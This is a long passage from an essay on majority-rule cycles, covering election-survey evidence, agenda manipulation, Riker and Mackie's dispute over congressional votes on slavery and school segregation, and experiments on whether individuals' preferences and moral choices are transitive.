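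In four elections, Barbaro and Kurella found a cycle among parties below the Condorcet winner. Across all the surveys, five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates (0.06 per cent) formed a cycle.

Other recent studies have mostly had similar results. Barbaro and Kurella report that Romain Lachat and Jean-François Laslier found almost no cycles in party elections. Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat every other, but that every election had at least one party that no other party beat. Barbaro and Kurella, by contrast, found that a strict winner nearly always exists. Still, if an unbeaten party is chosen, there is no other party that a majority prefers to it.

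Earlier research identified two likely cycles in national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016. The new study includes neither. Its data begin in 1996, and it had to leave out most recent American presidential elections because the surveys asked for ratings of only two candidates. The study therefore shows that such cycles are rare, but not that either earlier finding was wrong.

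An election may not choose the Condorcet winner even when one exists. In the Netherlands, the party D66 won only 7 per cent of the vote in 2010, but it beat every other party head to head in the survey. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party only 61 per cent of the time. By contrast, 93.4 per cent of the parties and candidates that would have won a Borda count were also Condorcet winners. If the same held for moral principles, the one that a majority preferred to each alternative could be one that few people put first. Choosing between the Borda count and majority comparisons would then usually matter less than considering more than people's first choices.

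Because a person's numerical ratings can never form a cycle, Barbaro and Kurella can test whether combining people's preferences produces cycles, but not whether each person's own preferences are consistent.

### Why narrow majorities did not cycle

The closest contest in the study was the 2017 Dutch election, among the left-wing GroenLinks, the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. Of the 938 respondents, 342 preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD to D66. The VVD beat GroenLinks by only 376 to 368, and D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. In each comparison, the remaining respondents were indifferent. With margins of only 15 and 8, a slightly different sample might have produced a cycle.

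A cycle occurs if GroenLinks beats the VVD, the VVD beats D66, and D66 beats GroenLinks. Suppose nobody's ranking has ties, and add the number of people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD to the number who prefer the VVD to D66. Anyone who ranks the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66 is counted twice, anyone with the reverse ranking isn't counted, and everyone else is counted once. If both groups are majorities, the total is larger than the number of voters, so the ranking GroenLinks, VVD, D66 must be more common than its reverse.

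A cycle in one direction would require the ranking GroenLinks, VVD, D66 to outnumber its reverse. That is unlikely when voters see the parties on a line from left to right, because someone with this ranking likes the left-wing party best, the conservative party next and the middle party least. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the parties this way. The reverse ranking makes sense for anyone slightly to the right of centre. A cycle in the other direction would require the ranking VVD, GroenLinks, D66 to outnumber its reverse, and that ranking also puts the middle party last.

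Barbaro and Kurella illustrate the point by imagining 16 extra respondents. If all 16 ranked the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66, they would reverse both majorities, but only about one person in twenty holds that ranking, so the chance of drawing 16 in a row is practically zero. The example is a simplification, because a new sample leaves some people out as well as repeating others. But of the 368 people who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD, 318 did not prefer the VVD to D66. Drawing more people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD therefore helps to reverse one majority, but usually does not help to reverse the other and may even strengthen it.

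The same counting argument applies to any three options. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires ABC to outnumber CBA, BCA to outnumber ACB, and CAB to outnumber BAC. If the options lie on a line, one of these conditions requires a ranking that puts the middle option last to have more supporters than the reverse ranking, which puts it first. A large electorate can therefore avoid cycles without being perfectly single-peaked. This matters because almost every possible ranking has at least one supporter in a large survey. In the Dutch case, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences among the three parties.

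Barbaro and Kurella tested how far ideology explains people's ratings of parties by comparing each rating with the distance between the respondent and the party on a left-right scale. People gave clearly lower ratings to parties further from their own position. The statistical model accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in ratings, which Barbaro and Kurella consider a very good fit, but that figure includes differences between individual respondents and between elections. Left-right distance alone accounts for about 51 per cent.

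It is harder to show that left-right thinking prevents cycles. A direct test would compare elections with and without cycles, but almost none had cycles. In a January 2025 draft of the study, Barbaro and Kurella said they therefore could not investigate the cause further.

Their data also suggest that a single line is not the whole explanation. Using factor analysis, which finds the underlying dimensions in a set of ratings, they found that 34 per cent of elections needed two dimensions and another 49 per cent needed three. Majorities in those elections were still almost always consistent, so views that vary along several dimensions are not enough to produce a cycle, at least among a small number of parties.

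### From parties to moral principles

None of these large studies asked people to rank moral principles, so we have to judge how far their results apply to moral principles. The Center for Effective Government, a research centre at the University of Chicago, describes the left-right pattern as a finding about partisan elections. The hospital's three principles for rationing a drug have no equally familiar order. Some people might see the lottery as a neutral compromise between the other two, while others might see it as a refusal to think about the patients.

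Evidence from outside party politics shows that cycles can be rare even when the options don't fall along a familiar line. Song describes studies by Nicholas Mattei and colleagues of Netflix users' ratings of 17,770 films. In three random selections of 2,000 films each, they examined every set of three films that had more than 350 voters. Between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent of those sets formed a cycle. Sergey Popov and colleagues examined twelve presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with five candidates, and drew 3,000 new samples of ballots from each election. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of the samples had a cycle.

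Films probably avoid cycles because some are more popular than others. Song's own data, from surveys of German voters between 1977 and 2019, support this explanation. Respondents rated politicians from −5 to 5, and among 181,579 sets of three politicians, only 206, or about 1 in 881, formed a cycle. The politician with the lower median rating won the majority comparison in only 213 of the 41,512 pairs whose medians differed, and never when the medians differed by more than one point. A cycle is very unlikely when one option is generally better liked than a second, and the second is generally better liked than a third.

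Serious moral disagreements may not have such clear differences in popularity. A random set of three films can include a classic and a flop, but an ethics committee usually drops unpopular principles early and argues about the ones with similar support. The rates for films and politicians may therefore understate the risk of cycles for the moral questions that people most want a vote to settle.

Group size also matters. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked polls, studied more than 10,000 polls on non-political matters. He found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least ten votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Under impartial culture, by contrast, larger groups have slightly more cycles. The decline in Myers's polls fits the finding of Regenwetter and colleagues that sampling error causes most cycles in small groups.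 A national survey of moral values might have no cycle even if cycles often appear on committees of ten people from the same country.

The election surveys also differ in covering at most nine parties, whereas a list of moral principles could easily be longer. Fifty principles form 19,600 sets of three. If these cycled at the same 0.06 per cent rate as the sets of parties, we would expect about twelve cycles. Most of them might be well below the top and not affect which principle wins.

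Adjustable rules are a more serious problem than long lists of options. If a rationing rule sets both a share of doses for the worst-off and an age limit, we can picture each possible rule as a point on a map. Three committee members have ideal rules that form a triangle on the map, and each prefers rules closer to their own ideal.

Any rule the committee adopts must lie off at least one side of the triangle. The point on that side nearest to the rule is closer to the ideals of both members at its ends, so those two would vote to replace the rule with that point. This is true of every rule, so no rule is a Condorcet winner.

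Large groups can face the same difficulty. Barbaro and Kurella note that when options vary in more than one dimension, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if people's ideals are arranged symmetrically around a central point, which is highly unlikely in a large electorate. Without that symmetry, cycles can extend across the whole range of options. This is compatible with their results because voters choose among a few existing parties and cannot propose slightly different versions of them. A public consultation on three finished rationing policies therefore resembles the election surveys much more than one that lets people negotiate the details.

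A large public's views on a few fixed moral options probably do not cycle often, but this is an inference from votes on other subjects. Researchers could test it directly without much difficulty by asking about 1,000 people to rank the hospital's three principles and comparing the numbers who hold opposite rankings. A cycle like the original committee's would require each of the committee's three rankings to be more common than its reverse. If even one clearly was not, the survey would rule out that cycle.

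## Disputed cycles in votes on slavery and school segregation

When the hospital committee can adjust both the share of doses for the worst-off and the age limit, whoever chooses which changes come to a vote can lead the members far from their current rule. Suppose member 1 wants a 40 per cent share and an age limit of 60, member 2 wants 60 per cent and 60, and member 3 wants 40 per cent and 80. Each member prefers the rule closer to their ideal, counting one percentage point as equal to one year. The chair starts from a rule near the middle of these three ideals.

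| Vote | Current rule | Proposal that beats it | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45%, age 65 | 45%, age 56 | Members 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 45%, age 56 | 36%, age 56 | Members 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 36%, age 56 | 63%, age 83 | Members 2 and 3 |

All three members like the final rule less than the original rule. It is 33 from Member 1's ideal, up from 7, and 23 from each of the other two members' ideals, up from 16. A fourth vote could restore the original rule unanimously and complete a cycle. Three more votes of the same kind would instead take the committee to 81 per cent and an age limit of 101. Each proposal is roughly the mirror image of the current rule across the line joining two members' ideals, moved slightly closer to that line, so those two members gain a little and the third loses much more.

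In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that we should generally expect this when options vary along two or more dimensions. Unless people's ideals are arranged symmetrically, virtually all the options belong to a single cycle, so a chain of majority votes leads from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem requires only that people's preferences change smoothly and that no two people have the same preferences in any small region. As McKelvey noted, an agenda can even lead to an option that everybody likes less than some alternative, as the chair's agenda did.

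The theorem shows that such an agenda exists, but not that people will follow it. Member 1 voted for the first two changes and could have blocked them by looking ahead. *Limits on Agenda Control* (Feld, Grofman and Miller) finds that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' ideals than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics* (Grofman 1993) also describes outcomes as relatively central and stable, even when the cycle covers every option.

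### Riker's case against the will of the people

William Riker drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), where he argued against populism, by which he meant the belief that votes reveal what the people want. *Can Populism Be Defended* (Dowding 2006) separates two parts of Riker's argument. First, Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that no voting rule gives the one correct summary of people's preferences, since reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same rankings. Second, he argued that even if a society settled on one rule, nobody could rule out that strategic voting or a cleverly chosen agenda had produced a given result.

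Riker therefore called election results arbitrary. Dowding explains that Riker meant they could not reflect the "true" structure of people's preferences, not that they were random. Riker still supported democracy because elections let voters remove bad rulers.

Riker needed actual cases to show that the problem mattered in practice. He looked for politicians who, when losing on one issue, introduced a second to split the majority against them, a skill he called heresthetics. His most ambitious example was American slavery. According to Mackie's *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (2003), Riker believed that Democratic leaders had kept slavery off the agenda since the Missouri Compromise of 1820 so that the party could compete on economic questions, where it was strong. Northern Whigs, and later Lincoln's supporters, then used slavery to break up the Democratic coalition.

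Gerry Mackie wrote *Democracy Defended* (2003) to refute Riker and the many political scientists who had come to see democracy as chaotic and meaningless. Much of the book re-examines Riker's historical cases one by one.

### Two amendments that may have killed a bill

A "killer amendment" defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, explains that this requires a cycle if everyone votes sincerely. A majority must prefer the original bill to no bill, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer no bill to the amended one.

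Riker found this pattern in two votes in the House of Representatives, 110 years apart. In 1846, during the war with Mexico, the House considered giving President Polk money to negotiate a peace. David Wilmot, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in any land the country acquired from Mexico. In 1956 the House considered federal aid for building schools, and Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed limiting the aid to states with integrated schools. Leaving out some smaller groups in 1846, Riker's reconstructions have the same structure:

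| Ranking, from best to worst | Group in 1846 | Group in 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Amended bill, original bill, no bill | Antislavery northern Democrats | Northern Democrats |
| Original bill, no bill, amended bill | Southern Democrats | Southern Democrats |
| No bill, amended bill, original bill | Antiwar northern Whigs | Republicans |

These three rankings are the same as the hospital committee's. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells Riker's reasons for the 1956 rankings. The Republicans, for instance, opposed federal aid in general but supported integration, so they preferred no bill to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original.

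The House votes first on an amendment and then on the bill, with the amendment if it passed. In Riker's account, the first and third groups pass the amendment, and the second and third groups then defeat the amended bill. The first and second groups would have passed the original bill, but the House never votes on it.

#### The Powell amendment

Congress's records of the 1956 votes fit more than one explanation. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, points out that Riker gave two versions of the story. In the earlier version, either the House's preferences formed a cycle or opponents of school aid voted for the amendment as a tactic. If the Republicans really preferred the original bill to the amended one and backed the amendment only to sink the bill, the original bill would have been the Condorcet winner. Republicans and southerners would have carried it against the amended bill,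 and all the Democrats together would have carried it against having no bill. The roll calls would have been the same if there had been a cycle.

Riker's later version drops the cycle and explains the bill's defeat by tactics alone. Northern Democrats could have responded tactically by voting against an amendment they liked in order to save the bill, but Riker argued that their constituents' irrational preferences prevented this. Mackie replies that the same issues came to a vote in 1957 and the same legislators did vote against the amendment, which he thinks refutes Riker's later version. The legislators may have learned from losing the bill in 1956, but that would mean inexperience had held them back more than their constituents had.

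Other critics doubt that southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If most of them preferred no bill, then no bill was the Condorcet winner and Powell's amendment did not cause the bill's defeat. The House never voted between the original bill and no bill, but party leaders had asked members how they would vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found these tallies, called whip counts, and published their findings in 2003. Enough southern Democrats supported the bill or leaned towards it that it would have passed easily, and Evans and colleagues concluded that there had been a cycle.

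The whip counts are the best evidence for this part of Riker's account, because they cover the comparison that the House never voted on. Members may have told their leaders what the leaders wanted to hear, but the margin was apparently large. However, the southern Democrats' views do not show whether the Republicans sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original. The amendment therefore probably caused the bill to fail, but it is less certain that the House's preferences formed a cycle.

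#### The Wilmot Proviso

The evidence for a cycle in 1846 is weaker. In August the House passed the bill with the ban on slavery attached, so a majority voted for the amended bill over no bill. Riker's cycle requires a majority that preferred no bill to the amended bill. Some members may have voted for a bill they expected the Senate to change, but this is a guess about their motives. The Senate never voted on the bill, because the Whig senator John Davis was still speaking when the session ended.

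In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie argues that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record and that a corrected reading shows no cycle. He attributes the bill's initial failure to "mischiefs and blunders" and uses the roll calls to give his own account of how Congress defeated the proviso. Mackie seems to have the better argument here, because a majority vote for the amended bill is stronger evidence than an inference that most members would have preferred no bill.

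### The election of Lincoln

The four main candidates in the presidential election of 1860 were Abraham Lincoln, a Republican; Stephen Douglas, a northern Democrat; John Breckinridge, a southern Democrat; and John Bell of the Constitutional Union party. Voters could choose only one of them, so Riker had to estimate how each candidate's supporters ranked the other three. In his estimate, Douglas beats Lincoln, Lincoln beats Bell, and Bell beats Douglas. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), Riker concluded that any of these three could have won under some voting rule.

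Mackie examines the histories and ideologies of the four parties and arrives at a different order, with Douglas first, then Lincoln, Bell and Breckinridge. Under this order Douglas wins every head-to-head vote, as well as a Borda count and a runoff. Mackie and Riker disagree about the cycle because they disagree about whether Bell would have beaten Douglas.

Whether there was a cycle depends partly on an estimate of how Lincoln's supporters ranked Bell and Douglas. Lincoln won 39.8 per cent of the popular vote, Douglas 29.5, Breckinridge 18.1 and Bell 12.6. If every Breckinridge supporter preferred Bell to Douglas, Bell would have had 30.7 per cent against Douglas's 29.5, and would have needed nearly half of Lincoln's supporters to win. Riker thought that most of them preferred Bell, but if slightly more than half preferred Douglas, there was no cycle. Historians can make an informed guess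 from party platforms and earlier elections, but the ballots did not record voters' second choices.

Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) explains Lincoln's victory without a cycle. It argues that he won because the plurality rule ignored many voters' preference for Douglas over him, and because of how the electoral college turned votes into electors. Douglas came second in the popular vote but last in the electoral college. Mackie thinks defenders of democracy need not defend the electoral college, since its designers intended it to check majorities. He also doubts that we can know whether a Douglas presidency would have prevented the Civil War, since the South might have seceded anyway. The claim that a cycle led to the war therefore depends on both Riker's estimate of voters' second choices and a guess about what would have happened under a different president.

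### How much the record can show

Most legislative votes record members' choices between two options. A historian needs three such comparisons to find a cycle, and procedure often prevents one of them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins mention an exception. Two months after a race-based amendment killed a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, the House voted on the original bill. In other cases, historians have to infer the missing comparison from letters, speeches, whip counts or a party's general position.

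Even a complete set of votes would show preferences only if the votes were sincere. Mackie noticed that this creates a problem for Riker. To prove that someone manipulated a result, Riker had to know what the voters really wanted, yet he also argued that we cannot learn this from votes. He could answer that historians have other evidence, such as private papers. But if we can learn voters' preferences from such evidence, we can sometimes know whether the result matched them, and his claim that results are meaningless becomes much weaker.

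A systematic search is better than a list of famous cases, because authors tend to remember the votes that went wrong. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's roll calls from 1953 to 2004 for bills that members had amended and then defeated. They used a statistical method that maps members by how they vote, to see whether different coalitions had formed for the amendment and the final bill. They then studied the remaining cases individually. Five seemed to be true killer amendments, and four of those were new to the literature.

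Earlier scholars had identified five killer amendments (amendments that cause a bill to fail when it would otherwise have passed) in American history, and all five concerned race. Finocchiaro and Jenkins offer the plausible explanation that a northern Democrat who voted against integration to save a school bill would have had to explain a complicated tactic to constituents who cared deeply about the issue. Legislators may be especially unwilling to vote strategically on moral questions, which makes it easier for opponents to use such questions against them.

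The search counts only amendments that reached the floor and succeeded in killing the bill. Party leaders who see a killer amendment coming can refuse to let its author speak, and supporters of the bill can vote the amendment down. Preferences may therefore form cycles more often than the five cases found in half a century suggest. The election surveys do not settle this either, because they covered a fixed list of options.

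Reviewers disagreed about Mackie's book. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, found many "terrific points" in it that lawyers ought to know. Hinich (2005), in a review with the same title as the book, *Democracy Defended*, thought its treatment of social choice theory too argumentative. Dowding calls the historical chapters the best part, but thinks Riker's basic analysis of democracy still holds. He also complains that Mackie dismissed one good example as distasteful. Charles Plott and Michael Levine had designed an agenda to control their flying club's vote on which aircraft to buy. Dowding considers this a clear case of manipulation that shows how much a manipulator benefits from knowing things the voters don't.

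Ingham (2013) argues that Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker's premise that cycles occur regularly. But Ingham's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Riker's. He thinks cycles are more troubling for systems that give ordinary citizens a limited role, including the one Riker favoured, than for systems in which citizens decide policies themselves.

### Procedures that prevent cycles

Legislatures often keep the same policy for years, which is puzzling if majority votes can lead to almost any outcome. Kenneth Shepsle, a student of Riker's, proposed an answer in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), where he considered legislatures that vote on one dimension at a time. He and Barry Weingast later called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable because of the procedure.

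The hospital committee can do this by voting on the share of doses and the age limit separately. The members' ideal shares are 40, 60 and 40 per cent, so 40 beats any other share. Their ideal age limits are 60, 60 and 80, so 60 beats any other limit. The committee adopts these two values, and no proposal to change only one of them can win. A legislature can get the same effect by giving each subject to its own committee and restricting amendments to that subject.

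However, members 2 and 3 would both prefer a share of 50 per cent with an age limit of 70. The rule, which is exactly what member 1 wants, is stable only because the procedure stops the other two from proposing both changes together. They could use their majority to change the procedure, unless changing it is difficult. Shepsle's theory explains why cycles seldom disturb actual policy, but it does not show that the policy is what most people want. It may even help Riker's case, since the result depends on the procedure as well as on people's preferences.

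### Cycles as protection for minorities

The political scientist Nicholas Miller questioned whether stability is desirable. Pluralists, who see politics as competition among many overlapping groups, think democracy is safest when no group always wins, because losers who can hope for new allies have less reason to turn against the system. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, observed that the preference patterns pluralists consider stabilising are essentially the ones social choice theorists consider unstable.

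*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) gives a short proof of part of this argument. If someone is on the winning side of every comparison between two options, the majority's ranking is identical to theirs. Their ranking is transitive, so there is no cycle. If someone is on the losing side every time, the majority's ranking is the exact reverse of theirs, so again there is no cycle. Whenever there is a cycle, therefore, nobody wins every comparison or loses every comparison.

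But a group can spread wins and losses among its members without a cycle if one option is a widely acceptable compromise. Suppose three people rank four options ADBC, BDAC and CDBA. The majority ranking is D, then B, then A, then C, which gives the group a definite answer. Each person loses when D is compared with their own favourite and wins when D is compared with either of the others' favourites. Miller himself doubts that being a permanent winner matters much, because someone can lose several comparisons between minor options and still get their first choice.

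Miller's result covers only people whose preferences count in the vote. Enslaved people had no vote in 1846, so no change of coalition in Congress could make them winners. Winning some comparisons is also a poor substitute for winning the most important one. In Riker's version of the 1956 vote, every group in the House won at least one comparison, but the bill failed, and children in segregated schools got neither the new buildings nor integration.

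## How consistent one person's values are

Real people may not be consistent in their values. The hospital committee example assumed that each member was. Two papers on machine learning, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), make the same assumption about imaginary people whose combined preferences form a cycle.

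Hardly anyone argues outright that one person's values rarely conflict. If that were true, we could blame a group's inconsistencies on the way it combines its members' views. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) come closest to arguing it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about questions such as what to tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and then asked participants which values were wiser than which. They write that value conflicts are "often illusory", for instance because one of the "values" is really a slogan, or because the two values apply in different situations. About 4 per cent of the time they found no way to reconcile two values, and the combined answers contained one small cycle. But these conflicts were between participants, and each participant judged only three pairs of values, which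 is too few to tell us much about any one person's consistency.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an online essay about how an AI might work out what a person wants, takes the opposite view. It describes one human's values as a "contradictory, messy, incoherent mess" and calls conflicts between different humans the "easier case".

Whether either view is right depends on what counts as a conflict. Someone may hold two values that favour different options, may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or may change their answer to the same question from one day to the next. The evidence for each of these is very different.

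### When a person's own values disagree

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that acting on any value has consequences that go against some of the person's other possible values. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) turns this idea into a formal definition, which implies that certain pairs of values always conflict. If Schwartz is right, such conflicts are a normal part of having more than one value.

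People who ask strangers for advice often describe such conflicts. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, studied 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma. One writer was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, and the model's labels were fulfilment and stability. In the careers forum, security often conflicted with growth and self-actualisation. In the other three forums, on friendship, questions for men and questions for women, it more often conflicted with respect, connection or commitment. Two of the researchers checked 800 of the model's answers, and both accepted 92 per cent of them.

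The posts show that many ordinary people find their own values in conflict, and that the same conflicts recur. They can't show how often this happens, because people who find a decision easy don't usually ask strangers about it. The method also assumes that each option has one main value behind it, so it could count a dilemma as a conflict of values when the writer was mostly unsure of the facts, such as whether a new job would last. Each dilemma had only two options, so none could contain a cycle.

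### Criteria that act like voters

When there are three options, someone who judges by several criteria can end up in the same position as the committee. The doctor in an earlier example did so by counting how many of her values favoured each patient. In *Sources of transitivity*, the philosopher Daniel Muñoz (2022) finds this way of judging implausible as an account of what is better, because it ignores the size of the differences. An option that was slightly better in two respects and vastly worse in a third would count as better overall.

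But a more sensible rule can also lead to a cycle. Suppose a doctor knows that estimates of the years a patient will gain are rough. If two patients' estimated gains differ by at least five years, she treats the one who would gain more. Otherwise, she treats the one who is more ill.

| Patient | Estimated years gained | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Most ill |
| B | 13 | In between |
| C | 16 | Least ill |

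She treats A before B and B before C, because in each case the gains differ by only three years and the first patient is sicker. But she treats C before A, because C would gain six more years. She has only two criteria, and she has applied her rule correctly every time. Muñoz discusses a similar case that the philosopher Toby Handfield constructed from height and weight.

Spending money can have the same structure. Muñoz retells an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who was thinking of adding a fireplace to his house. A basic fireplace seemed worth $800, and a more comfortable one seemed worth $300 more, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace.

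The doctor could avoid the cycle by combining both criteria into a single score. If she counts each step in severity as worth four years, A has 18 points, B has 17 and C has 16. But she would then have to decide exactly how many years a step in severity is worth, and she may have adopted the five-year rule because she couldn't.

### Students choosing marriage partners

Kenneth May, who proved the theorem about majority voting between two options, also looked for cycles in individuals. By the usual account, he asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

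| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is better than Y in intelligence and money, Y is better than Z in intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X in looks and money. Later writers usually report that 17 of the students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the pattern that counting criteria would produce. The abstract of May (1954), *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, mentions "observed circularities of preferences" and a theory that predicts them when people use many criteria, but it doesn't give the number of students. May concluded that utility theory, which represents preferences by giving each option a number, could not describe many people's economic preferences even approximately.

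Seventeen out of 62 is 27 per cent, which seems high. To interpret that figure, we need to know how many cycles would appear if every student had a consistent ranking but some answered carelessly.

### How a slip imitates a cycle

Suppose someone's true ranking is ABC, but for each pair there is a probability e that they give the wrong answer, independently of their other answers. Their answers form a cycle in two cases:

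- They are right about A and B and about B and C, but slip on A and C. The probability of this is (1 − e)²e.
- They slip on A and B and on B and C, but are right about A and C. The probability of this is e²(1 − e).

Adding these together gives

e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e).

If people with a consistent ranking make a mistake in one comparison in ten, 9 per cent of triples will look cyclic. If people answer at random, 25 per cent will, so someone with no preferences will still answer about three triples in four consistently. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't prove that someone has a ranking, and a moderate rate doesn't prove that their preferences are cyclic.

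Slips probably produce fewer cycles than this formula predicts, because people are more likely to slip when two options are close, and A and C are the furthest apart. If the chance of a slip is 10 per cent for neighbouring options but 2 per cent for A and C, the proportion of cyclic triples falls from 9 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

In May's experiment, 17 of 62 students reportedly made choices that formed a cycle, all in the direction that counting criteria would predict. Random answers would produce a similar number of cycles, but about equally in both directions. If slips are equally likely on every pair, the chance of a cycle in one particular direction is at most 4 in 27, whatever the students' true rankings are, so we would expect at most about nine such cycles among 62 students. If the reported figure is right, equal slips explain it poorly, and some of the students probably did judge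 by counting criteria or in some similar way. But each student made each choice only once, so we can't tell whether they would have made the same choices a week later.

Some researchers assume that cycles are mistakes. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) describes a way to obtain a ranking from someone's repeated choices by reversing the less important preferences that cause cycles. This resembles ranked pairs, the voting rule that sets aside the smallest majority in a cycle. The method is a practical way to reach a decision from inconsistent answers, but it produces a ranking whether or not the person had one, so its success is not evidence that the person's values are consistent.

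### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky dealt with careless answers by asking people the same questions many times. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a later replication with modern prices, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40. As with the doctor's five-year rule, someone might ignore a difference of 1 in 24 and choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but choose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last.

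Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. He concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive.

Counting the majority of a person's answers is a kind of vote, so it can produce Condorcet's paradox within one person. Michel Regenwetter noticed this after looking for cycles in election surveys. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. When her student offers her two places to meet, she always chooses the nearer one. From nearest to farthest, the three meeting places are ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays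 and CAB on Fridays. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her combined choices look cyclic even though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

We can test for cycles without making this mistake by allowing someone's ranking to change, but requiring it to be transitive at every moment. If a person prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent of the time, they must hold both preferences at once at least 80 per cent of the time. They must therefore prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, if P(AB) is the proportion of the time that they choose A over B, and similarly for the other pairs, then

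P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

The professor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest total that passes. A second professor chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over C 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so he cannot have had a transitive ranking on every occasion.

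Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded this limit for at least one set of three gambles, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already reported in 1985 that only one violation was significant by Tversky's own majority standard. Their correction attracted little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over twenty years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. However, a 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues favoured Tversky's conclusions over the alternatives it considered, although these did not include transitive rankings that change over time.

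Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students compared modern versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Two of the 54 sets of results significantly exceeded the limit. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each set, we would expect two or three by chance. However, both violations came from the same student, and each had a less than 1 per cent probability of being so large by chance, so that student may really have made circular choices.

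The researchers got a similar result from 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies, including May's. Only four sets exceeded the limit significantly. But pooled answers can stay within the limit even if some of the people who answered had cyclic preferences, so this result does not rule out that May's 17 students really had them.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice passes easily, because 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is 1/2, well under the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues divided each student's answers into 20 rounds and counted the cyclic triples in each round. Their counts add up to 905 cyclic triples out of 10,800, or 8.4 per cent, which is what the formula gives for a slip rate of about 9 per cent. The proportion was about 11 per cent for cash and less than 3 per cent for the other prizes. In five of the 54 sets,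 about a quarter of the triples were cyclic, the proportion expected from coin tossing. None of these five sets exceeded the limit significantly.

The experiments provide little proof that individuals have lasting cyclic preferences, but they don't show that individuals have steady rankings either. A profile requires one ranking from each person, but the professor would give different rankings on Monday and Friday.

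### The same moral question on different days

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. This is much closer to the hospital's moral decision than a choice between gambles for sandwiches is. Each description gave eight facts about the patient, including how many years of life the transplant would add, how long the patient had been waiting, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink, and how many violent crimes they had committed.

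Participants answered 60 questions in each session and could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order each time so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest of these, seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, while in the two with the most trade-offs, four facts favoured each patient. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

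For each repeated question, the researchers worked out which patient each participant usually chose and how often they chose the other one. On average, participants chose the other patient between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often on questions with more trade-offs.

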